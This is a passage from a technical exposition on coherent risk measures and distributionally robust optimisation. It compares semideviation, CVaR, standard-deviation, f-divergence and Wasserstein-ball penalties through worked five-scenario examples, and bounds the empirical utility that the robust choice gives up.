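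Values of γ above 1 push the members of U away from P, and some scenario may end up with a negative weight. In the ten-point set, the worst distribution for A gives scenario 5 a weight of 0.1, half its weight in P. That weight falls to zero at γ = 2 and would be −0.1 at γ = 3. Values of γ up to 1 are safe for any coherent measure, but the largest safe value depends on U. If R is just some measure of spread, even γ = 1 may be too large.

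### Semideviation and absolute deviation

*Mean-semideviation* counts only shortfalls below the mean. In the utility form that Gangwani and Sinha take from Ruszczyński and Shapiro, it is

ρ(X) = E_P[X] − γ E_P[max(0, E_P[X] − X)].

Option A falls short of its mean by 0.4 in scenario 1 and 0.2 in scenario 2, so its average shortfall over the five scenarios is 0.12. With γ = 0.5, A is worth 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, which is 0.01 less than B.

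To find the distribution behind this number, give each scenario k a coefficient h_k between 0 and 1, and consider the average of h_k times the shortfall E_P[X] − x_k, where a payoff above the mean counts as a negative shortfall. This average is largest when h_k is 1 for every payoff below the mean and 0 for every payoff above it, and it then equals the semideviation. Collecting the terms that multiply each x_k gives the weights

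q_k = (1/K)(1 + γ(h_k − h̄)),

where h̄ is the average of the coefficients. The weights add to one because the differences h_k − h̄ add to zero. For A, the coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 have an average of 0.4, and the weights come to 0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. A's expected payoff under them is 0.34, as it should be.

A's payoff in scenario 3 equals the mean, so the coefficient for that scenario doesn't affect the value. Setting it to 1 gives the weights 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.14, under which A is again worth 0.34. Ruszczyński and Shapiro show that, for payoffs that vary, the worst distribution is unique exactly when no scenario's payoff equals the mean. When it is unique, the robust value changes smoothly with small changes in the payoffs. The robust value has a kink at A because the worst distribution there is not unique.

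The requirement that no weight be negative limits γ. A scenario's weight is lowest when its own coefficient is 0 and all the others are 1. Then h̄ is (K − 1)/K and the weight is (1/K)(1 − γ(K − 1)/K). This is nonnegative when γ is at most K/(K − 1), which is 1.25 for five scenarios and falls towards 1 as the sample grows. The range that works for every sample size is therefore γ ≤ 1. In the 2004 text of their paper, Ruszczyński and Shapiro describe the limit of 1 as necessary for any nontrivial distribution, which is slightly too strict for a small sample of equally likely scenarios.

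*Mean-deviation* replaces the shortfall with the absolute distance from the mean, E_P[|X − E_P[X]|]. The derivation is the same except that the coefficients run from −1 to 1. A scenario's weight is lowest when its coefficient is −1 and the others are 1, which makes it (1/K)(1 − 2γ(K − 1)/K). This is nonnegative when γ ≤ K/(2(K − 1)), or 0.625 for five scenarios, and γ ≤ 1/2 keeps the weights nonnegative for every K.

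The limits differ by a factor of two because the average absolute deviation is exactly twice the semideviation (0.24 against 0.12 for A). Deviations from the mean add to zero, so the total distance of payoffs above the mean equals the total distance of payoffs below it. Mean-deviation with weight γ is therefore the same rule as mean-semideviation with weight 2γ. This means that mean-semideviation still penalises upside variation, even if someone adopts it to avoid doing so, at least when the shortfalls enter as a plain average.

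### Mixing the mean with CVaR

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.4 and five scenarios, it averages the two lowest payoffs, which gives 0.1 for A. If αK is not a whole number, the last scenario counts in part. At α = 0.3, the worst 30 per cent consists of all of scenario 1 and half of scenario 2, and A's CVaR is (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2)/0.3, or about 0.067. A single formula covers every case:

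CVaR_α[X] = max over z of { z + (1/α) E_P[min(0, X − z)] }.

For A at α = 0.4, any z from 0.2 to 0.4 attains the maximum. These values separate the two lowest payoffs from the rest.

CVaR alone ignores everything outside the tail. Gangwani and Sinha therefore use a mixture,

ρ(X) = (1 − γ)E_P[X] + γ CVaR_α[X],

in which the penalty R is the mean minus CVaR. For A this is 0.3. With γ = 0.2 the mixture values A at 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, the same figure that mean-semideviation gave with γ = 0.5.

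The ambiguity set behind CVaR contains every distribution that gives no scenario more than 1/(αK), which is 0.5 here. An adversary choosing from it puts 0.5 on each of the two worst scenarios. Shrinking the set towards P leaves all distributions whose weights satisfy

(1 − γ)/K ≤ q_k ≤ (1/K)(1 + γ(1 − α)/α).

With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the bounds are 0.16 and 0.26, and the worst distribution for A is again 0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16. The lower bound reaches zero at γ = 1, where the mixture is pure CVaR, so 1 is the limit on γ. Unlike the limits for the two deviations, this limit is no looser in small samples, as long as α leaves at least one whole scenario outside the tail.

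Ruszczyński and Shapiro derive the same risk measure from a different measure of spread. Given a reference point z, each unit by which a payoff exceeds z has weight 1, and each unit by which it falls short has weight (1 − α)/α. The mean minus CVaR is the smallest average weighted distance that any choice of z gives. At α = 0.4, the weight on shortfalls is 1.5. For option A with z = 0.2, the payoffs above z contribute 0.24 to the average and the one below contributes 0.06, for a total of 0.3. The CVaR penalty therefore measures deviation from a quantile of the payoffs, while semideviation measures it from the mean.

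Why did the two measures agree on A, down to the weights? Multiply the CVaR penalty by α. The result is the sum of E_P[X] − x_k over the worst fraction α of scenarios, divided by K. It grows as α takes in more scenarios that pay less than the mean, and shrinks once α starts to take in scenarios that pay more. Its highest value is therefore the average shortfall:

E_P[max(0, E_P[X] − X)] = max over α of α(E_P[X] − CVaR_α[X]).

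Mean-semideviation with weight γ thus gives each option its lowest mean-CVaR value across levels α, where the weight at level α is αγ. For A, the lowest value occurs at α = 0.4, where the weight is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

This identity also explains a result about *second-degree stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another in this sense if everyone who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk finds it at least as good. Equivalently, its CVaR is at least as high at every α, including α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean–Risk Models*, showed that semideviation penalties respect this ordering if their weight is not too large. When γ ≤ 1, each mixture in the identity gives the dominating option at least as high a value, so the lowest of the mixtures does too. A decision maker who uses mean-semideviation with such a γ therefore never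 strictly prefers a dominated option.

### Why the standard deviation fails

The standard deviation is the most familiar deviation measure, but subtracting all of it from the mean violates monotonicity, as the prize in scenario 5 showed. Subtracting a smaller multiple can also violate it. An option that pays 0, 0, 0 and 1 in four equally likely scenarios has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. With a multiplier of 0.707, the option is worth 0.25 − 0.306 = −0.056, although it never pays less than zero.

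The implied weights show what has gone wrong. For a standard-deviation penalty, the worst weight on scenario k is

q_k = (1/K)(1 − γ(x_k − E_P[X])/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of X. In the example the prize lies 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so its scenario receives a weight of about −0.056, and the other three receive about 0.352 each. The weights add to one but they are not probabilities, and under them a larger prize makes the option worse.

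Lower range dominance gives the exact limit on γ. For a fixed distance between the mean and the minimum, the standard deviation is largest when all scenarios but one have the minimum payoff. The standard deviation is then √(K − 1) times that distance, so γ can be at most 1/√(K − 1). This limit is about 0.577 for four scenarios, 0.5 for five and about 0.032 for 1,000. Within the limit, the rule is coherent for that sample size, but any fixed positive γ becomes too large once the sample is big enough.

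Ruszczyński and Shapiro prove the corresponding negative result, that no positive multiplier works if P has events of arbitrarily small probability. The result covers every *order-p* deviation with p above 1. An order-p deviation averages the p-th powers of the absolute deviations and takes the p-th root, so order 1 is the absolute deviation and order 2 is the standard deviation. For finite samples they also give a bound on γ, which is 1/(√K − 1) when the probabilities are equal and p = 2. For four scenarios this equals 1. They present the bound as necessary, but the example shows that it is not sufficient, because γ = 0.707 satisfies it.

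The limit of 1/2 for absolute deviation does not generalise to 1/2^(1/p) for order p. At p = 2, this formula gives a range of 0 to 0.707, which is valid for two or three scenarios but fails for four or more. The payoffs 0, 0, 0, 1 are a counterexample. The problem does not arise in Gangwani and Sinha, who define mean-deviation with the plain absolute deviation and γ ≤ 1/2. The higher-order measure they list is a semideviation.

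Semideviations of higher order satisfy lower range dominance with γ = 1 for every p and every K, because each shortfall is at most the distance from the mean to the minimum, and the p-th root of the average of the shortfalls' p-th powers cannot exceed the largest shortfall. For the payoffs 0, 0, 0, 1, the mean is 0.25 and the order-2 semideviation is about 0.217, so subtracting all of it from the mean leaves about 0.033, which is still above the minimum payoff of 0.

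The fault does not appear with option A. With a multiplier of 0.707, the standard-deviation rule values A at 0.2 and uses no negative weights. A's payoffs are symmetric around their mean, and none lies far from it. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's consistency results also hold for the standard deviation when distributions are symmetric or bounded. The fault can arise when payoffs are skewed by a rare large gain.

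### How the penalties treat windfalls and setbacks

Two more options show how the measures differ. Option W pays 0.2 in four scenarios and 1.2 in the fifth, and option S pays 0.6 in four and −0.4 in the fifth. Both have the same mean as A, 0.40, so the robust values of the three options can differ only through the penalty.

| Penalty R | A | W (windfall) | S (setback) | Largest γ with five scenarios | Largest γ safe for every K |
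|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semideviation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Absolute deviation | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Order-2 semideviation | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Mean minus CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | none above 0 |

Gangwani and Sinha describe mean-semideviation as capturing downside risk. It does respond to downside risk, but it gives the same penalty to the windfall (W), a rare gain, and the setback (S), a rare loss of the same size. CVaR at α = 0.2 penalises S four times as heavily as W. A decision maker who mainly worries about an occasional disaster therefore has good reason to choose CVaR, or a semideviation of order 2, over the plain semideviation.

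The choice of measure can also change which option is preferred, even when the measures penalise another option equally. Mean-semideviation with γ = 0.5 and the CVaR mixture with α = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 both value A at 0.34. But mean-semideviation values W at 0.32, below B's 0.35, while the mixture values W at 0.36, above B.

The difference comes from how each measure assigns its weights. The mixture always gives 0.26 to each of the two worst scenarios and 0.16 to each of the others, whatever the payoffs are. This makes it a *spectral* measure, one whose weights depend only on the scenarios' rank. Fröhlich and Williamson favour spectral measures because they are easy to interpret and cover the range of attitudes to risk systematically. The weights in mean-semideviation depend on how many scenarios fall below the mean. For W, four scenarios fall below it and share the extra probability, so each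 gets 0.22 and the windfall gets 0.12. For S, the one bad scenario gets 0.28.

### Preferences that have this form

*Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion* (Grant and Polak, 2013) gives axioms for preferences that can be represented by V = μ − ρ(d). Here μ is the mean utility under a given probability, and d lists the deviation from that mean in each state. The dispersion term ρ corresponds to the penalty γR and is the premium the agent would give up to remove the uncertainty. The key feature of these preferences is *constant absolute uncertainty aversion*, meaning that adding the same utility to every outcome leaves the premium unchanged.

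That is translation equivariance, which is a weak requirement. Any translation-equivariant rule has this form, since the gap between the mean and the value then depends only on the deviations. The class therefore includes many of the known models of ambiguity. It also includes the entropic measure, whose dispersion is θ log E_P[exp(−d/θ)]. Coherent measures are the members whose dispersion has the further properties of R. Chambers, Grant and colleagues relax translation equivariance. In their model the agent still cares only about mean utility and its dispersion, but the premium may change as the mean rises, as it would for someone who minds uncertainty less when better off.

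*Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation* (Siniscalchi, 2009) adds a symmetry requirement. Two options are *complementary* if their utilities add to the same total in every state, as those of W and S always add to 0.8. Complementary options have the same spread by any usual measure, so in this model they receive the same adjustment, and a choice between them reveals only which has the higher mean. The central axiom, complementary independence, makes these choices consistent. If an agent weakly prefers each of f and g to its complement, they also weakly prefer any mixture of f and g to the same mixture of the complements.

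From this and more standard axioms, Siniscalchi derives a unique baseline probability p and a value equal to the mean under p plus an adjustment. The uniqueness matters because a worst-case rule alone does not determine a centre, since one can split the same ρ around any member of U, with a different penalty each time. A decision maker with a sample takes P from the data, whereas an economist who observes only choices can recover p from those between complementary options.

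The adjustment depends on how the option's utility covaries with a set of *adjustment factors*, each representing one source of ambiguity. With K states, the most economical version has at most K − 1 factors. Only one is needed for Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $10, and the baseline gives each colour a probability of one third. The factor is 0 for red, 1 for blue and −1 for green, and the adjustment is minus the absolute covariance between the bet and the factor. A bet on red is then worth 10/3, a bet on blue 0, "red or green" 10/3 and "blue or green" 20/3. These values reproduce the usual preferences for red over blue and for "blue or green" over "red or green".

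A coherent measure gives the same numbers if its U contains every possible composition of the urn, from no blue balls to 60. The weight on the adjustment is already as large as it can be. Doubling it, for example, would value the bet on blue at −10/3, though the bet cannot lose money, and the implied distributions would include urns with a negative number of blue balls. To rule out such cases, Siniscalchi imposes monotonicity as a separate condition that restricts the baseline, the factors and the adjustment jointly.

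If the agent also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence, the model becomes a special case of maxmin expected utility in which X and −X have the same penalty. U is then symmetric around P, so if it contains Q, it also contains the reflection of Q through P, 2P − Q. The sets behind semideviation and absolute deviation have this symmetry, but the set behind the CVaR mixture with α = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 does not, because reflecting its worst distribution for A through P gives scenarios 1 and 2 weights of 0.14, below the lower bound of 0.16.

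Observed choices also cast doubt on the third property of R, subadditivity. Siniscalchi discusses an example by Mark Machina with four states. States 1 and 2 together are as likely as states 3 and 4 together, but nobody knows how the probability divides within each pair. The first bet pays $4,000 or $8,000 in the first pair and $4,000 or nothing in the second. The second bet pays $4,000 in both states of the first pair and $8,000 or nothing in the second. If the agent treats the states within each pair alike, and the two pairs alike, both bets have a mean of $4,000.

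The first bet has two ambiguous swings of $4,000, and the second has one of $8,000. By subadditivity, the penalty for the two smaller swings together is at most the sum of their separate penalties. By homogeneity, that sum equals the penalty for the large swing. A coherent measure that respects the symmetry must therefore rank the first bet at least as high as the second. Machina conjectured that people who dislike ambiguity would prefer the second bet, where half the outcomes carry no ambiguity, and Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido confirmed this pattern in an experiment. Siniscalchi's model can accommodate it with an adjustment that is never positive but is not concave. A coherent penalty therefore misdescribes how people feel about ambiguity in at least some cases, though this matters less when the penalty is only a tool for handling a finite sample.

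## Penalties that come from a ball around the sample

Semideviation and CVaR start from a measure of spread, and their ambiguity sets follow from it. We can also start with the set. The decision maker chooses a distance between distributions and a radius, and takes U to be the *ball* of all distributions within that radius of P. The robust value is coherent for any distance, but the penalty differs. With some distances, it is a multiple of the standard deviation, and with others, it depends on how steeply the payoff changes with the scenario, even if the payoff has never varied in the sample.

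### The chi-square ball

The *chi-square distance* of Q from P compares each weight q_k with the 1/K that P gives it. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, define it as half the average of (Kq_k − 1)² over the scenarios and set the radius to r/K. U then contains every list of nonnegative weights that add to one and satisfy

½[(Kq₁ − 1)² + … + (Kq_K − 1)²] ≤ r.

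Kuhn and colleagues leave out the factor ½, so a radius of r/K here is a radius of 2r/K in their formulas.

To find the worst member, write q_k = 1/K + u_k. Let m be the mean of the K payoffs and σ their standard deviation, with Var = σ². The changes u_k add to zero, and the ball requires u₁² + … + u_K² ≤ 2r/K². We want the changes that make Σu_k x_k as low as possible. Ignoring for now the requirement that no weight be negative, the Lagrangian is

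Σu_k x_k + η Σu_k + (λ/2)(Σu_k² − 2r/K²).

Setting its derivative with respect to u_k to zero gives u_k = −(x_k + η)/λ. These changes add to zero only if η = −m, so each scenario gains weight in proportion to how far its payoff lies below the mean. The worst Q uses the whole radius, which means Kσ²/λ² = 2r/K², or λ = Kσ√(K/(2r)). The expected payoff falls by Kσ²/λ, and substituting λ gives

R(X) = √(2r·Var/K), with weights q_k = (1/K)(1 − √(2r/K)(x_k − m)/σ).

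These are exactly the weights behind a standard-deviation penalty with γ = √(2r/K).

Option A has a variance of 0.08. At r = 0.1125 its penalty is √(0.045 × 0.08) = 0.06, and the worst-case weights are 0.26, 0.23, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14. A is therefore worth 0.34, the same as under mean-semideviation with γ = 0.5 and under the CVaR mixture, but the weights fall in equal steps as the payoff rises instead of taking only two values, as they do there. A and B tie at r ≈ 0.078.

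The radius r/K makes the penalty easy to interpret. Since σ/√K is the standard error of the sample average, the penalty is √(2r) standard errors, and with r fixed it shrinks as fast as the sampling error does. (How large r should be is a separate question, which depends on the results it gives.)

The result can also be derived without calculus. Kuhn and colleagues show that the chi-square distance, in their normalisation, equals the largest value of (E_Q[X] − E_P[X])²/Var(X) over all payoffs X. The ball therefore consists of the distributions that move no payoff's expectation by more than √(2r/K) times its standard deviation. So R(X) is at most √(2r·Var(X)/K), even when the formula's weights would be negative.

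### Cutting off negative weights

The formula gives the lowest weight to the highest payoff, so it is valid as long as

√(2r/K)(max X − m) ≤ σ.

For A this holds up to r = 1.25. It holds for every possible option only if γ is at most 1/√(K − 1), the limit on the standard-deviation penalty, which means r ≤ K/(2(K − 1)). This bound is 0.625 for five scenarios and close to one half in a large sample. With r fixed, γ = √(2r/K) shrinks at the same rate as the limit, so a small enough r satisfies the condition at every sample size.

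For larger r the ball and the formula can part ways. A member of U is a distribution by definition, so a weight that the formula would make negative stops at zero. With that constraint included, the Lagrange conditions give

q_k = max(0, (z − x_k)/λ),

where z and λ adjust until the weights add to one and Q lies on the edge of the ball. Scenarios that pay more than z drop out. As r grows, more of them do, until only the lowest-paying scenarios have any weight.

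The table compares the formula with the actual penalty for A, the windfall option W (0.2 four times and 1.2 once) and the setback option S (0.6 four times and −0.4 once).

| r | √(2r/K) | A, formula | A, ball | W and S, formula | W, ball | S, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1125 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.283 | 0.273 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
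| 10 | 2.00 | 0.566 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

W's penalty stops growing at 0.2 because its robust value has reached its lowest payoff. S's penalty keeps growing until the ball contains the distribution with all its weight on the setback. So a small chi-square ball penalises a rare gain and a rare loss alike, as the standard deviation does, while a large one mostly penalises the loss.

This truncation restores monotonicity because, without negative weights, a higher payoff cannot lower the value. The mean minus one standard deviation gave −0.2 to the option that pays 1 in scenario 5 and nothing otherwise. In the matching ball, with r = 2.5, the worst member gives scenario 5 no weight, so the option is worth 0.

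Negative weights also make computation harder, which was Duchi and Namkoong's main reason for preferring the ball. Suppose someone chooses a number θ and receives −|θ − s|, where s is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The payoff is concave in θ for every s. Its standard deviation is 0.75 at θ = 0, 1.02 at θ = 1 and 1.41 at every θ of 2 or more. A curve that climbs and then levels off isn't convex, so subtracting a multiple of it from the mean can create several local optima. Kuhn and colleagues note that problems with a mean–variance objective can be NP-hard even when each scenario's payoff is well behaved. The robust value stays concave, because a nonnegative weighted average of concave functions is concave, and so is the lowest of several concave functions. Mixed strategies avoid the difficulty even without the ball, because their payoffs are linear in the probabilities, which makes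 the standard deviation convex.

How wrong can the formula be? If the payoffs lie in an interval of length M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that

max(0, √(2r·Var/K) − 2Mr/K) ≤ R(X) ≤ √(2r·Var/K).

The formula is therefore never too low, and it is too high by at most 2Mr/K. This error shrinks like 1/K, while the penalty shrinks like 1/√K. The left-hand side is of limited use as a lower bound on the penalty, though, because it is positive only when σ exceeds M√(2r/K). In that case no weight turns negative and the formula is already exact, so the lower bound is zero whenever the formula is not exact.

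We can get a better lower bound by reducing γ just until the highest payoff has zero weight. The resulting distribution is in the ball, so when the formula fails, the penalty is at least Var/(max X − m). For W this bound is 0.2, which is exact. For A it is also 0.2, but the true penalty at r = 2.5 is 0.273.

The formula is exact whenever the number of scenarios, K, is at least 2rM²/Var. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and r = 2, 45 scenarios are enough. Duchi and Namkoong also show that, once the sample is large enough, the probability that the formula is inexact falls exponentially in K.

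### Other divergences, and why most of them agree

The chi-square distance is one of the *f-divergences*, which measure the distance of Q from P by the average of f(Kq_k) over the scenarios, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The function f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-square distance, and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Near P, every ratio Kq_k is close to 1. If f is smooth there, we can expand it as f(1 + d) ≈ ½f″(1)d². (The linear term doesn't matter, since adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves every distance unchanged.) A small ball for any smooth f is therefore nearly a chi-square ball, and for a ball of radius δ

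R(X) = √(2δ·Var/f″(1)) + terms that vanish faster than √δ.

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for payoffs that are bounded under P and functions f that are twice continuously differentiable near 1. For empirical distributions, they credit Lam with the Kullback–Leibler case, and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong with the extension to other divergences. Gotoh, Kim and Lim derived a similar expansion, including its higher-order terms, for the version that allows every distribution but penalises distant ones.

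If f is not smooth, the penalty need not be proportional to √δ. One example is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event. It corresponds to f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which has a kink at 1. The ten-point set is the ball of radius 0.1 in this distance, restricted to the observed scenarios. For δ ≤ 1/K, the penalty is δ times the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so it is proportional to δ and the three middle payoffs have no effect on it. At δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.08 for A and 0.10 for both W and S. For a larger radius, the robust value is δ times the lowest payoff plus (1 − δ) times CVaR at level 1 − δ.

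The *Kullback–Leibler ball* leads back to the entropic measure. Let θ be the Lagrange multiplier on the radius. For a given θ, the lowest value of E_Q[X] plus θ times the relative entropy is the entropic measure, so

ρ(X) = max over θ > 0 of { −θ log E_P[exp(−X/θ)] − θδ },

and the worst weights are proportional to exp(−x_k/θ). For A with δ = 0.0225, the same as r/K in the chi-square example, the best θ is about 1.32. The weights are 0.264, 0.227, 0.196, 0.168 and 0.145, and A is again worth 0.340.

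When the radius δ is fixed, doubling the payoffs doubles the best θ, so rescaling the payoffs doesn't change rankings, though it can when θ is fixed. Someone who likes the entropic formula but not its dependence on the unit of utility can therefore fix δ and let θ adjust.

The two balls differ more on skewed payoffs. At this radius the chi-square penalty is 0.085 for both W and S, while the Kullback–Leibler penalty is 0.080 for W and 0.089 for S. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, raising a weight uses up less of the radius than lowering it by the same amount. The penalty is therefore larger for S, whose worst case raises the weight of one bad scenario a lot, than for W, whose worst case lowers the weight of one good scenario.

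A finite sample always meets the requirement that payoffs be bounded, but a fitted model P may not. The requirement is not always necessary. Kuhn and colleagues show that for normally distributed payoffs, the Kullback–Leibler penalty is exactly √(2δ) standard deviations, and the worst distribution is normal with the same variance and a lower mean. Heavier tails can make the method unusable. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) considers lognormal losses, a common model for skewed quantities. The expectation of exp(−X/θ) is then infinite for every θ, and the worst-case CVaR over a Kullback–Leibler ball is infinite however small the radius. A chi-square ball around the same model gives a finite answer.

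The worst-case risk over a chi-square ball can also be infinite. For example, the entropic measure with θ = 1 is finite for exponentially distributed losses with a rate of 1.5, but every chi-square ball around that model contains distributions whose tails decay at a rate of only 0.9, for which the measure is infinite. Jin and colleagues conclude that the divergence has to suit both the risk measure and the tails of the model.

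### Moving the scenarios

An f-divergence depends only on the scenarios' probabilities. If a retailer's scenarios are levels of demand, shifting probability from a demand of 100 to one of 101 counts the same as shifting it to 1,000. The *Wasserstein distance* also depends on how far apart the scenarios are. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand, one of which is moved to form the other. Each load's mass is multiplied by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of these products. With a radius of 0.06, the decision maker guards against moving all of the probability by 0.06, or a tenth of it by 0.6, or a hundredth of it by 6. Because probability can move to values outside the sample, a Wasserstein ball can include distributions with outcomes that the sample missed.

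We now need to know what an option pays at scenarios nobody has observed. Let s be the position of a scenario and x(s) the payoff there. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the steepest slope of x: the smallest number for which |x(s) − x(s′)| never exceeds L times the distance from s to s′. Moving a mass q over a distance d lowers the expected payoff by at most q·L·d. Adding up the moves, whose total cost is at most the radius ε, gives

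R(X) ≤ εL.

Kuhn and colleagues show that this is an equality when x is concave and s can be any point in the space. To see why, suppose s is a price and the five observed prices are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Option A pays s, and option B pays 0.35 at any price. A third option, F, pays 0.5 if the price is at least −0.1, and loses 10 for every unit the price falls below that.

A has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its penalty at ε = 0.06 is 0.06. Lowering every price by 0.06 is one worst case. F is flat over the whole sample, but its steepest slope is 10, so its penalty should be 0.6. Moving the 20 per cent of probability at s = 0 down to −0.3 uses the full 0.06 and lowers the expected payoff by only 0.4, because F stays flat for the first 0.1 below zero. Moving 5 per cent down to −1.2 uses the same amount and lowers the expected payoff by 0.55. Moving 1 per cent down to −6 lowers it by 0.59.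 Moving smaller masses further brings the loss as close to 0.6 as we like, though no single distribution attains it.

The argument fails if the probability mass can't move far enough. If the price cannot fall below −0.5, the best attack moves 12 per cent of the probability from 0 to −0.5, and F's penalty is 0.48. The formula εL is then only an upper bound. A payoff that isn't concave may also stop falling. Tam and Pesenti (2025), in *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, give the example of x(s) = sin(s) with a radius of 3. The steepest slope is 1, so the bound is 3, but the payoff lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot fall by more than 2.

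Tam and Pesenti also give a lower bound for payoffs that are partly linear. If x(s) is a Lipschitz function of some coordinates of s plus a linear function of the others, the penalty is at least ε times the size of the linear part's slope. With x(s) = sin(s₁) + 2s₂ and straight-line distance, the linear part has a slope of 2 and the steepest slope overall is √5, so the penalty lies between 2ε and 2.24ε. The two bounds are equal when the whole payoff is linear. Such bounds are useful because L can be hard to find. Kuhn and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for some convex losses.

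The Lipschitz penalty can be large even when the standard deviation is zero. F's observed payoffs have no spread, so its chi-square and Kullback–Leibler penalties are zero at every radius and it ranks above both A and B, but it ranks last under the 1-Wasserstein ball. Similarly, if the five observed prices had been evenly spaced between 0.39 and 0.41, A's standard deviation would have been below 0.01 and its chi-square penalty close to zero, but its Lipschitz penalty would still have been 0.06. When the formula is exact, the sample affects the empirical value but not the penalty, which depends on the decision maker's description of how payoffs vary with prices. F's penalty is therefore only as reliable as the claim that F loses 10 per unit in a region where no price has been observed.

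A Wasserstein ball can also be combined with the other measures. Suppose the decision maker values each distribution by the CVaR mixture with α = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, then takes the lowest value over the ball. For a concave payoff on an unrestricted space, a formula of Kuhn and colleagues implies an extra penalty of εL(1 − γ + γ/α). The factor multiplying εL is 1.3 here, so A falls from 0.34 to 0.262. The worst case lowers the payoff in scenarios that are already in the tail, and the mixture gives those scenarios 1.3 times their weight in P.

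### From the steepest slope to the typical slope

The extreme moves that hurt F use up little of the ball's radius because the distance between distributions grows only in proportion to how far probability moves. The *p-Wasserstein distance* raises the length of each move to the power p before averaging, and takes the p-th root at the end. With p = 2, one long move adds far more to the distance than several short moves covering the same total length. The best attack on F now moves 9 per cent of the probability from 0 to −0.2 and lowers the expected payoff by 0.09. In the limit as p goes to infinity, each scenario may move by at most ε, and the robust value is the average of the lowest payoffs within ε of each observed scenario. In machine learning, this last version is called adversarial training and is used to make models less sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

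| Ball around the five prices | A | B | F | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, r = 0.1125 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | F |
| 1-Wasserstein, ε = 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.10 | B |
| 2-Wasserstein, ε = 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.41 | F |
| ∞-Wasserstein, ε = 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | F |

For p above 1 and a small radius, the penalty is approximately

R(X) ≈ ε (E_P[‖∇x(s)‖^q])^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1)

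and ‖∇x(s)‖ is the steepness of the payoff at s. With p = 2, this is ε times the root-mean-square slope at the observed scenarios. It is a *gradient penalty*, which depends on sensitivity near the data, whereas the Lipschitz penalty depends on sensitivity anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues state three conditions for the approximation. The slope must not change arbitrarily fast, large moves must not lower the payoff faster than the p-th power of the distance, and certain averages of the slope must be finite. For p = 2 they also give a bound that holds at any radius, which adds ½ε² times the fastest rate at which the slope changes.

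F has a corner at −0.1, which violates the first condition, but rounding off the corner would make little difference. The slope of F is zero at all five observed prices, so the gradient penalty is zero. The actual penalty of 0.09 equals 25ε² and comes entirely from the terms the approximation drops. Halving the radius would cut it to about 0.02. A gradient penalty therefore gives poor protection against a steep section of F some distance from the data, even though the ball it is derived from extends past the sample.

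The penalty depends on what counts as a scenario and how we measure the distance between scenarios. In a game, the natural scenario is the table of payoffs. With the other players' strategies fixed, this reduces to a pair of numbers, the payoffs of A and B. Suppose either number could be wrong by any amount. The payoff of a strategy that plays A with probability p is linear in the pair, and its Lipschitz constant under straight-line distance is √(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 1 for either action alone and 0.71 for an even mixture. Even B now has a penalty, because its steady 0.35 might be mistaken too. The robust choice plays A about 86 per cent of the time at ε = 0.06 and about 59 per cent at ε = 0.2. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar result from Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, who found that as the radius of a Wasserstein ball grows without limit, an investor does best to split the money equally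 among all assets.

If we instead measure the distance between two payoff pairs by the larger of the two errors, the Lipschitz constant is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every strategy. All strategies then have the same penalty, ε, so the robust choice is the same as the empirical choice at any radius.

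## How much empirical utility the robust choice gives up

If every option has the same penalty, the robust choice is also the empirical choice, so it gives up no empirical utility. If the penalties differ, the robust choice may have a lower empirical value than some other option. The *loss from robustness* is the expected utility of that other option, the *comparator*, minus that of the robust choice. A short argument bounds this loss under P.

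### The comparison inequality

Write V(x) for the empirical value of option x and R(x) for its penalty. Let b be the robust choice, which maximises V − γR, and let s be any available comparator. Then

V(b) − γR(b) ≥ V(s) − γR(s),

V(s) − V(b) ≤ γ(R(s) − R(b)),

V(s) − V(b) ≤ γR(s).

The first line holds because b has the highest robust value. The second line rearranges the first, and the third follows because R(b) is at least zero whenever P belongs to U. The proof assumes nothing about the number of options, the shape of the payoffs or where the scenarios came from, and s may depend on the sample. If the optimisation stops at an option whose robust value is within η of the best, each bound grows by η.

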